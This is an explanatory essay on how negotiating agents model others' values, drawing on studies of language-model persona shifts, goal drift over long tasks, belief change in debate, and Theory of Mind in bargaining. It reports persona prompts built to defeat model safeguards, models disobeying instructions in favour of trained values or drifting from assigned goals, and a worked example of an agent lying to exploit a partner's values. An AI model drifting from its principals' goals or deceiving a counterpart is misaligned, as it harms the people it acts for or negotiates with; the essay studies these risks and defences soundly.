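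Alice can adopt facts about the world that the program infers from Bob's actions, since a spot that is empty for Bob is empty for her too, but adopting his values this way would be a mistake. Suppose a developer extended the program to explain Bob's actions by his priorities, and it concluded that equality has a weight of 7. The routine would return this conclusion in two forms, one attributed to Bob and one that could be added directly to Alice's own beliefs. If the program stored both, Alice would take on Bob's weight for equality as her own.

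The Hanabi program avoids this because it may make assumptions only about the colours and numbers of cards. Anyone who also let it make assumptions about values would have to specify whose value each statement describes, or write a rule that rejects a second weight for the same value.

### How restoration can fail

The guarantee holds only if the program reaches the step that loads the copy. Developers can write their own code for revising explanations, and some of it runs while the program holds Bob's beliefs. If that code failed and the agent carried on, it would negotiate for Alice using Bob's values. To prevent this, a developer can make the program load the copy however the routine ends, and check the belief base against the copy before the agent acts.

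The design also has only one backup. If the developer's code started a second switch before the first had finished, the program would overwrite the copy of Alice's beliefs with its estimate of Bob, and later restore the wrong beliefs.

When the program scores a rule, the copy also contains the facts about an imagined outcome, such as Bob being at the northern spot. The program deletes these facts only after loading the copy. If it stopped between those two steps, it would have the right values but a false belief about where Bob is.

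The copy also covers only the belief base. Suppose the agent has a neural network that predicts which offers are good, and trains it on every score it calculates. Scores based on Bob's values would then alter the network that helps choose Alice's offers, and loading her belief base would not undo that. It also would not take back a message the agent had sent while reasoning as Bob. A developer can avoid both problems by blocking training and outgoing messages during a switch.

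### One network for every perspective

An agent built on a language model has no separate store of values to copy. The same parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, produce its answers whether it speaks for itself, for Alice or for Bob. The answers differ because of the context, which is the text the model processes before each answer. This includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's earlier replies.

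Ordinary use does not change a model's parameters, so if Alice deletes the entire context, she gets back exactly the model she started with. But if she only tells the model to stop thinking like Bob, everything it said as Bob stays in the context and can still affect its answers.

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) proposed thinking of a language model as holding many perspectives at once, one of which the context brings out, and argued that it is misleading to think of the model as an individual with its own values. The study compared four ways of inducing a perspective in 16 models and reported that changes of context could also shift a model's perspective unexpectedly. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) similarly treats the cultural patterns in models' output as regularities produced by training and use rather than as internalised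 values.

Training leaves models with lasting tendencies. Most behave like a helpful assistant by default, and some favour certain values strongly enough to disobey instructions. So an agent's "own" values could mean either these trained tendencies or the goals in its instructions, and the experiments differ in which they test.

### Switching on instruction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far models move from their default when told to play a role. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and averaged them for each role and for the default assistant. The difference between the default average and the average of the roles is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position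 along this axis indicates how closely its current state resembles its default.

Instructions can change behaviour a great deal. When asked harmful questions without an assigned role, the three models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When prompts assigned them a persona likely to comply, the rate was 65.3% to 88.5%. Those prompts were designed to defeat the models' safeguards, so the figures show how large the effect of a role can be but don't predict how a model will behave when it considers a fisher's view of a rule.

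Some evidence suggests that models return easily from borrowed values. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis in its next reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on that message and much less on where the model was before. A model that has been speaking for Bob may therefore move most of the way back when Alice asks it a practical question. However, each message also depends on the earlier conversation, so the analysis can't fully separate the influence of the message from that of the model's previous position.

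The models stayed close to their default when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when discussing emotional problems or AI's own nature. They also moved away from it when asked to write in a particular person's voice, and asking a model to answer as Bob is such a request.

Roles can also affect answers on other subjects. In another experiment, a model in one of the 275 roles answered a harmless question and then a harmful one. The further the model was from its default in the first answer, the more often its second answer was harmful (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). This suggests that a model told to judge rules as Bob might also become more willing to tell him the smallest catch Alice would accept. It does not show that a role persists without the instruction to play it, because that instruction was still in the context.

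### Drift over a long task

An agent may also drift from its instructions gradually, without anyone telling it to. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report*, using a simulation where a model manages an investment fund. Its standing instructions tell it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. As the quarters pass, it receives news and emails that favour the other goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1.

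After 30 quarters, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions just stated that the goal was profit. Telling them to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions reduced the drift considerably. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With strongly worded instructions, these showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

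Alice's case is closer to another version of the simulation, in which the agent has to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one. Arike and colleagues told agents to minimise emissions, but to start by maximising profits until the fund reached a certain size. The agents had to notice when this happened and switch to minimising emissions. The researchers then observed them for ten more quarters.

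Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, some of which followed 64 quarters of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought low-emission shares as instructed but kept more of its polluting ones the longer it had spent pursuing profit. An agent can thus return to its own goal without undoing what it did under the borrowed one. Alice's program might go back to her values but leave open an offer it had made while reasoning from Bob's.

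Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so context length was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. The researchers consider this only suggestive evidence that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour.

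The newer models usually gave the goal back. Menon and colleagues reversed the roles of the two goals, so that the agent pursued low emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then had to return to profit. They scored drift by what the fund held at the time:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right shares − wrong shares) / total budget

A fund with 70% of its money in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. All the newer models recognised when to return, and most scored low over the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main exceptions after the 32-quarter phase.

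The agents did worse when they took over from a weaker agent. The researchers gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had pursued the temporary goal for 32 quarters and then continued for ten more. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced drift to zero within the next ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered fully from a similar record, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

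A goal can also outlast the instruction that set it. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its standing instructions to require low emissions and left the rest of the record in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering usually switched too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The record of their own behaviour was enough to keep these two models on a goal that no longer appeared in their instructions, though without that record they would have had nothing to continue.

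In these simulations, both the borrowed goal and the goal the agent had to return to came from instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when instructions conflict with values a model seems to have acquired in training. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each carried out 12 programming tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the other value.

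When the instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the instruction was to pass on user data without anonymising it, comments about privacy led both GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 to disobey. Comments in favour of useful data almost never led these two models to give up privacy, but they did lead Grok Code Fast 1 to do so. The comments were present while the agents worked, so the experiment does not show whether the shift would last without them.

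A model reasoning from someone else's values can therefore end up using its own. Suppose Bob cares little about privacy and would publish everyone's catch. A model asked to judge rules on his behalf might reflect this view at first but later object to publication in his name. Alice's own values would not have changed, but her estimate of Bob's would be wrong.

### Moving towards the other side in conversation

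A model's views may change even if it only sets out to argue for them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned four models about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with potentially unsafe requests. Each model then either debated the issue with another model or received persuasive messages from it, and answered again. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which their choice of action implied a view. The table shows how often the models changed their answers or actions.

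| Model | Answer, after debate | Action, after debate | Answer, after persuasion | Action, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original position after a debate, and Claude 4 Sonnet moved 19.1. These are large changes for ten rounds of conversation, but they probably overstate how often models change their minds in general, because the researchers chose safety questions on which the two models disagreed. A change of answer also doesn't always bring two models closer, since they would still disagree if both changed sides.

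Reading had a smaller effect. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. In the persuasion experiments, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Alice could therefore ask her program about its views halfway through a negotiation, find them stable, and still see its offers change later.

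Geng and colleagues asked the second set of questions with the conversation still in the context, so their results show that views shift during a conversation, but not that the shift lasts into a new one.

Groups of models can also move in a direction that none of them favoured at the start. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three. In dilemmas where someone has to harm one person directly to benefit others, all six rated the harm as more acceptable in a group. If they had only been converging, some should have become more accepting and others less. Human groups show a similar shift, apparently because people pay more attention to outcomes, whereas the groups of models either gave less weight to moral norms or became more impartial. If several fishers' programs discussed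 a rule that sacrificed Dan's income for everyone else's, they might accept it more readily together than any would alone.

### Keeping the two sets of values apart

Language models change perspective easily, which supports Montes's claim that agents can take up values other than those they started with. It also makes it less certain that they will keep their own values, because the sensitivity to context that a model needs to take Bob's view also allows it to drift. Still, some models can take up a new goal when asked and also resist drift. GPT-5.1 adopted a new goal when its instructions changed, and it returned to its main goal even when its context included a weaker agent's failures.

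Alice can reduce the risk by using a separate model for Bob. This model would receive the proposed rule and whatever she knows about him, and estimate how he would score the rule. The model that negotiates for her would see the score, labelled as an estimate of Bob's, but would never be told to think like him. She could use the same model for both roles, with separate contexts, but it would bring the same trained tendencies to each, and a model that strongly favours privacy may attribute that preference to Bob. Asking for a score would also be safer than asking for an essay in defence of Bob's position, since an essay might persuade the negotiating model.

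If a single model must do both jobs, Alice can start a fresh context after each switch, containing her original instructions and the labelled results. This removes the record that the model might imitate, but it also removes useful details, such as Bob's reasons for disliking races, unless someone includes them in a summary. If the model has already drifted, it may write a slanted summary. Memory that carries text between conversations creates the same problem. Training a model on its past negotiations would change its parameters, which a fresh context cannot reverse.

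Developers who can alter a model's activations can also hold it near its default. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and, whenever a model fell below it, moved the activations back up to that minimum. This reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability. A model limited in this way would probably be worse at speaking for Bob, so the limit makes more sense for the model that negotiates than for the one that simulates him.

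Alice can also test her program's values before and after a switch by giving it the same questions and small decisions each time. Asking it to state its goal is useful but not enough, because several of the models Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it. One early test isn't enough either, since GPT-5 mini could have passed a check at the start of its programming tasks and then failed every one by the ninth. Alice would also need to repeat some questions with no conversation in between, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

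Alice should want some changes in how her program rates rules. If it accepts Bob's claim that the northern spot is empty, it should give a lower rating to a rule that sends her there. With Montes's program, a developer can compare the formulas and weights before and after and see that only a fact has changed. To check this with a language model, Alice would have to ask it about cases in which the northern spot makes no difference, such as how to divide a catch that is already on the dock.

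## What agents gain from reasoning with others' values, and how it can be abused

If Montes and colleagues are right, an agent that can judge a rule as Bob would, and then return to Alice's values, should make proposals that Bob is more likely to accept. They did not test this against a second negotiator. The nearest evidence comes from simulated trading, in which programs model each other's goals, and from research on how people argue about politics.

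### Bargaining with a partner whose goal is hidden

In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) had programs play a board game called Colored Trails. Two players start at the centre of a five-by-five board of coloured tiles, each with four coloured chips. To move to a neighbouring tile, a player hands in a chip of that tile's colour. Each player's goal is one of the 12 tiles at least three steps away, and neither knows the other's goal. A step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and each unused chip is worth 50. Before moving, the players take turns proposing ways to redistribute the chips until one of them accepts or withdraws. Both players lose a point each round.

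The researchers compared three kinds of agent. A zero-order agent learns which offers its partner tends to accept, without attributing a goal to the partner. A first-order agent considers what it would do in its partner's place, so it can infer the partner's goal from the offers it receives. If the partner offers to swap a grey chip for a black one, the agent rules out every goal tile for which that swap would lower the partner's score. A second-order agent also considers what its partner can learn from its own offers. In one example, it can choose between an offer that lets its partner rule out five of its possible goals and an offer that rules out only two.

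At best, two zero-order agents gained over 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 turns. But each could get a larger share by adjusting its offers more slowly than its partner, and if neither adjusted at all, they repeated the same offers and never agreed. Replacing one of them with a first-order agent generally prevented this deadlock, but the first-order agent did so by making concessions, which left its zero-order partner with the larger share.

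Second-order agents usually got the larger share against first-order partners, and two second-order agents divided the gains fairly evenly. When two second-order agents negotiated, the rate of adjustment that was best for each agent was also best for the pair. But their best combined score was lower than that of two zero-order agents, partly because they spent rounds on offers they expected the other to reject. De Weerd and colleagues found no evidence that Theory of Mind directly increases the combined score, though it made agreement more stable. They attribute the cooperation to "calculated selfishness", since no agent gave anything up for its partner's sake.

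They also had 27 students play eight games against each kind of agent. On average, the students finished 60 points ahead of the zero-order agent and 50 points behind the first-order one. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the second-order agent, and these games tended to produce the most efficient trades. A first-order agent therefore did well against people but came off worse against a stubborn program. Alice's program could likewise model Bob accurately and still make most of the concessions.

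### Competing for the same partner

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) tests a later version of the game, in which two proposers each make a single offer to a responder, who can accept one or neither. All the players can see each other's goals, so a proposer uses Theory of Mind mainly to predict its rival's offer. The paper compares agents with zero- to fourth-order Theory of Mind. The table shows their average gains, on a smaller points scale, when the board, chips and goals stay the same from game to game.

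| Both proposers | Gain for each proposer | Gain for the responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | 15.0 | 21.4 | 51.4 |
| Second-order | 14.4 | 28.1 | 56.9 |

The second-order proposers found better trades, but because they were competing, the responder got the whole benefit. A second-order proposer offered her more than a first-order one did only if it believed its rival could also reason about others. Otherwise, it offered just enough to win.

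Theory of Mind was most useful when agents could learn little from experience. On the unchanging board, a first-order proposer facing a zero-order rival gained 16.8 points, not much more than the 15 a zero-order proposer gained. When the board, chips and goals changed every game, the first-order proposer gained 22.0. Its zero-order rival gained nothing, because it never learned what the responder would accept and asked for all the chips. Second-order reasoning further helped both the proposer and the responder. Third-order reasoning helped only the proposer that used it, and fourth-order reasoning added nothing.

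This suggests that Alice may not need a model of Bob for a daily decision about the same two spots, since trial and error could work almost as well. The model would be more useful to her when she proposes a rule that nobody has tried.

Both experiments are about goals, not values. All the players score outcomes by the same formula and know that they do. They differ only in where they want to go. It is as if Alice knew exactly what Bob means by equality and how much he cares about it, but not where he is heading.

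### Arguing from an opponent's values

Psychologists have studied values more directly through moral reframing, arguing for a position from the values of people who oppose it. People rarely do this unprompted. When researchers asked 93 liberal Americans to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, 74% appealed to values that liberals emphasise, such as fairness. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives emphasise more, such as loyalty, authority and purity, and 34% contradicted those values. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, 70% argued from conservative values and 8% from liberal ones.

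Most people can recognise that a reframed argument is more likely to persuade the other side. Given two ready-made arguments, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly chose the reframed one. Of those who chose correctly, 20% of liberals and 6% of conservatives still said they would not send it, perhaps because they did not share its values. A program that switches perspective could help people think of such arguments, which is harder than recognising them.

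Reframed arguments also had some effect on their audience. The table shows how much they raised support on a five-point scale.

| Position | Reframed appeal | Compared with | Audience | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Purity | Fairness | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Fairness | Loyalty and authority | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Fairness | Conservatives | 0.58 |
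| English as official language | Fairness | An unrelated article | Liberals | 0.42 |

These are moderate changes in opinions that people reported just after reading. A much larger experiment, with 13,544 Americans, tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations. The effects on attitudes varied little between the parties, which counts against the idea that a message works best when it targets one side's values.

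In other research, a message about protecting the "purity and sanctity" of the land led Republicans to take financial action, such as donating or committing to divestment, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The studies may disagree partly because message writers differ in how well they understand their audience. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Red, blue, and morally alike* that reframing works for climate change when it does not rest on incorrect assumptions. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) also found that students who had taken an online course reframed messages more accurately than students still waiting to take it.

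So an argument from Bob's values may help Alice a little, if she has his values right. It probably won't make him accept a rule that would leave him much worse off.

### Training models to reconcile opposed aims

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 language model with 14 billion parameters by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. They used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that aims to minimise costs and one that aims to maximise quality. Each copy had to pursue its own persona's aim while allowing for the other's, which it inferred from the conversation. The two had up to seven rounds to agree on a concrete plan.

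Another model decided whether they had agreed and scored the plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an objective made up of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Negotiations that failed scored 0. The researchers ran eight negotiations for each dilemma and compared each score with the rest:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

If seven plans score 4 and one negotiation fails, each success has an advantage of about 0.4 and the failure about −2.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write dialogue like that in the successes, and much less likely to write dialogue like that in the failure.

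During training, agreement on dilemmas kept for evaluation rose from about 91% to 97%. The researchers then had a different model compare answers to 100 such dilemmas, and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table shows how often the first model's answer resolved the conflict better. Random sampling makes a model's answers vary from run to run. Without it, the model always picks the most likely next word.

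| Comparison | With random sampling | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation vs. original | 63.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained by negotiation vs. trained alone | 72.8% | 67.7% |
| Trained alone vs. original | 41.8% | 39.8% |

The 57.1% result is weak evidence of improvement because it varied widely between runs (standard deviation of 9.8 points). The model trained alone learned the same objective from open-ended questions, without negotiating, and tended to give answers that fitted the objective but were impractical.

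In one dilemma, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The model trained by negotiation proposed guiding the client to confess to the authorities voluntarily. The original model proposed an anonymous process through a legal intermediary, which the judging model considered impractical.

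Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of negotiating from that of practising on dilemmas. They also did not measure how well the plans satisfied both personas, and they warn that quick agreement may be a sign of premature compromise. Another limitation is that neither copy scored more for getting its own persona a better deal, so, unlike Alice and Bob, neither had a reason to take advantage of the other. The experiment also did not compare negotiators who knew each other's values with negotiators who did not, which would directly test Montes's claim.

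### One estimate of Bob, three different offers

Montes concedes that an agent with a Theory of Mind may still act only in its own interest. Alice can use the same accurate estimate of Bob's values to make him a fair offer, a barely acceptable one, or a dishonest one.

Suppose that each fisher earns an average of 6 per season under the present rules. Alice proposes a rule that always gives her the better spot, so that she earns 10 and Bob earns 5, and she offers to pay him something out of her 10. Bob dislikes earning less than she does, and while he is behind he scores an outcome like this:

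Bob's score = his income − w × (Alice's income − his income)

Here w is how much Bob minds being behind. Suppose w is 1, and Alice's program has estimated it correctly. The present rules score 6 for Bob, so he will accept any offer he thinks scores more than 6. The table leaves out the tiny amount above 6 that an offer needs for him to accept it.

| Alice's offer | She pays | She keeps | Bob earns | Bob's true score |
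|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Barely acceptable | 2.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Dishonest | 1.17 | 8.83 | 6.17 | 3.50 |

To get Bob to accept the dishonest offer, Alice tells him that the better spot yields only 7.5. He then thinks the two of them will earn nearly the same, gives the rule a score of 6, and accepts an arrangement that is much worse by his own values than what he has now. Alice can tell which lie will benefit her because she knows his values. If Bob did not mind earning less than Alice, he would accept a payment of just over 1 however much he thought she earned, so she would gain nothing by lying about her income.

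Alice tells no lie in making the barely acceptable offer, which is the kind de Weerd's proposers made. People may disagree about whether it wrongs Bob. It leaves him no worse off, but Alice has used what she knows about him to keep almost all the benefit. The more precisely she knows his values, the less she has to leave him.

An appeal to someone's values can be objectionable even when it includes no false statement about income. The argument that raised conservatives' support for the Affordable Care Act was that more uninsured people meant more "unclean, infected, and diseased Americans". An advocate who found that description repugnant could still use it because it works. Moral arguments can also make people less willing to compromise. If Alice persuades Bob that a fishing rule is a matter of principle, he may refuse to renegotiate it when the fish move.

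### Why Bob might overstate his values

Bob can exploit the estimate too, if he knows that Alice's program adapts its offers to his values. From his formula, the smallest payment that he would accept is:

payment = (1 + 5w) / (1 + 2w)

Suppose he hardly minds being behind, so his true w is 0.1. If Alice knows this, she can offer him 1.25. If he convinces her that his w is 1, she has to offer 2. He then earns 7 to her 8, and with his true w he scores that outcome at 6.9 instead of 6. The most he can get by exaggerating how much he minds being behind is 2.5, because beyond that he would no longer be behind. To get more, he would have to exaggerate something else, such as an attachment to the better spot.

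De Weerd and colleagues describe the same tactic in Colored Trails. When a second-order agent expects to gain more from a false impression than an honest one, it may make offers that exaggerate the value of the chips it holds and play down the value of those it wants. To do this, it has to be able to reason about its partner's beliefs, which Montes's program can also do.

If both fishers exaggerate, they may lose the agreement. Alice would actually gain by paying anything less than 4, and Bob by receiving anything more than 1.25. But if Bob claims that his concern for equality means he can't accept less than 2, and Alice claims that she values achievement too highly to pay more than 1.5, no payment satisfies both claims. They keep the present rules and together give up 3 units of income a season.

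### Checking what Bob claims

Alice can compare Bob's claim with his past conduct. If he accepted a payment of 1.5 last season in the same circumstances, his w was at most 0.25, so his claim that it is 1 needs explaining. He may have changed his mind, or he may not have known what she earned.

Bob could also prepare for such a check. With a true w of 0.1, he scores a payment of 1.5 at 6.3, so turning it down lowers his score by 0.3 for the season. If his refusal convinces Alice to pay 2 from then on, he gains 0.6 in every later season. A record of past choices is therefore better evidence when Bob did not expect anyone to use it, or when the choices lowered his score by more than he could hope to recover.

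A claim of principle is harder to check from a ranking of preferences alone. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that a person who puts career ahead of relationships produces the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. It argues that systems should represent the reasons behind people's choices, and lists win-win negotiation as one use. Alice can test a reason once Bob states it. If he says that nobody should earn much less than anybody else, she can check whether he applies that principle when she is the one who earns less.

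She could turn this test into a commitment by proposing that a coin toss each season decide who gets the better spot, with the winner paying the loser whatever Bob's principle requires. Bob would then pay as often as he receives, so his average income would be 7.5 whatever the payment. If his true w is 0.1 and he doesn't mind being ahead, claiming a w of 1 would raise his average score by only 0.075, from 7.375 to 7.45, compared with 0.9 when Alice always had the better spot. The coin toss works because Bob has to state his principle before he knows whether he will pay or receive, so it would not work if he knew that he would usually win.

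Rules on disclosure could protect Bob. One rule might forbid false statements about the catch, which would rule out the dishonest offer but not the barely acceptable one. Another might require Alice's program to tell Bob which values it attributes to him and how it is using them, much as Rawls required of people who argue from beliefs they do not share. Bob could then correct a mistake or object to how the program uses his values, but he would also learn which value to exaggerate.

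Neither the trading simulations nor *Learning to Negotiate* tested remedies of this kind. De Weerd's trading agents could mislead each other but could not make binding commitments, and the two copies of the model in *Learning to Negotiate* had nothing to gain by misleading each other.

Alice could also promise to pay Bob 2.5 per season, whatever he says about himself. That is 1.25 more than the least he would accept if his w is 0.1, and 0.5 more if it is 1. Bob would then have no reason to exaggerate how much he minds being behind, and Alice's program would not need to estimate it.
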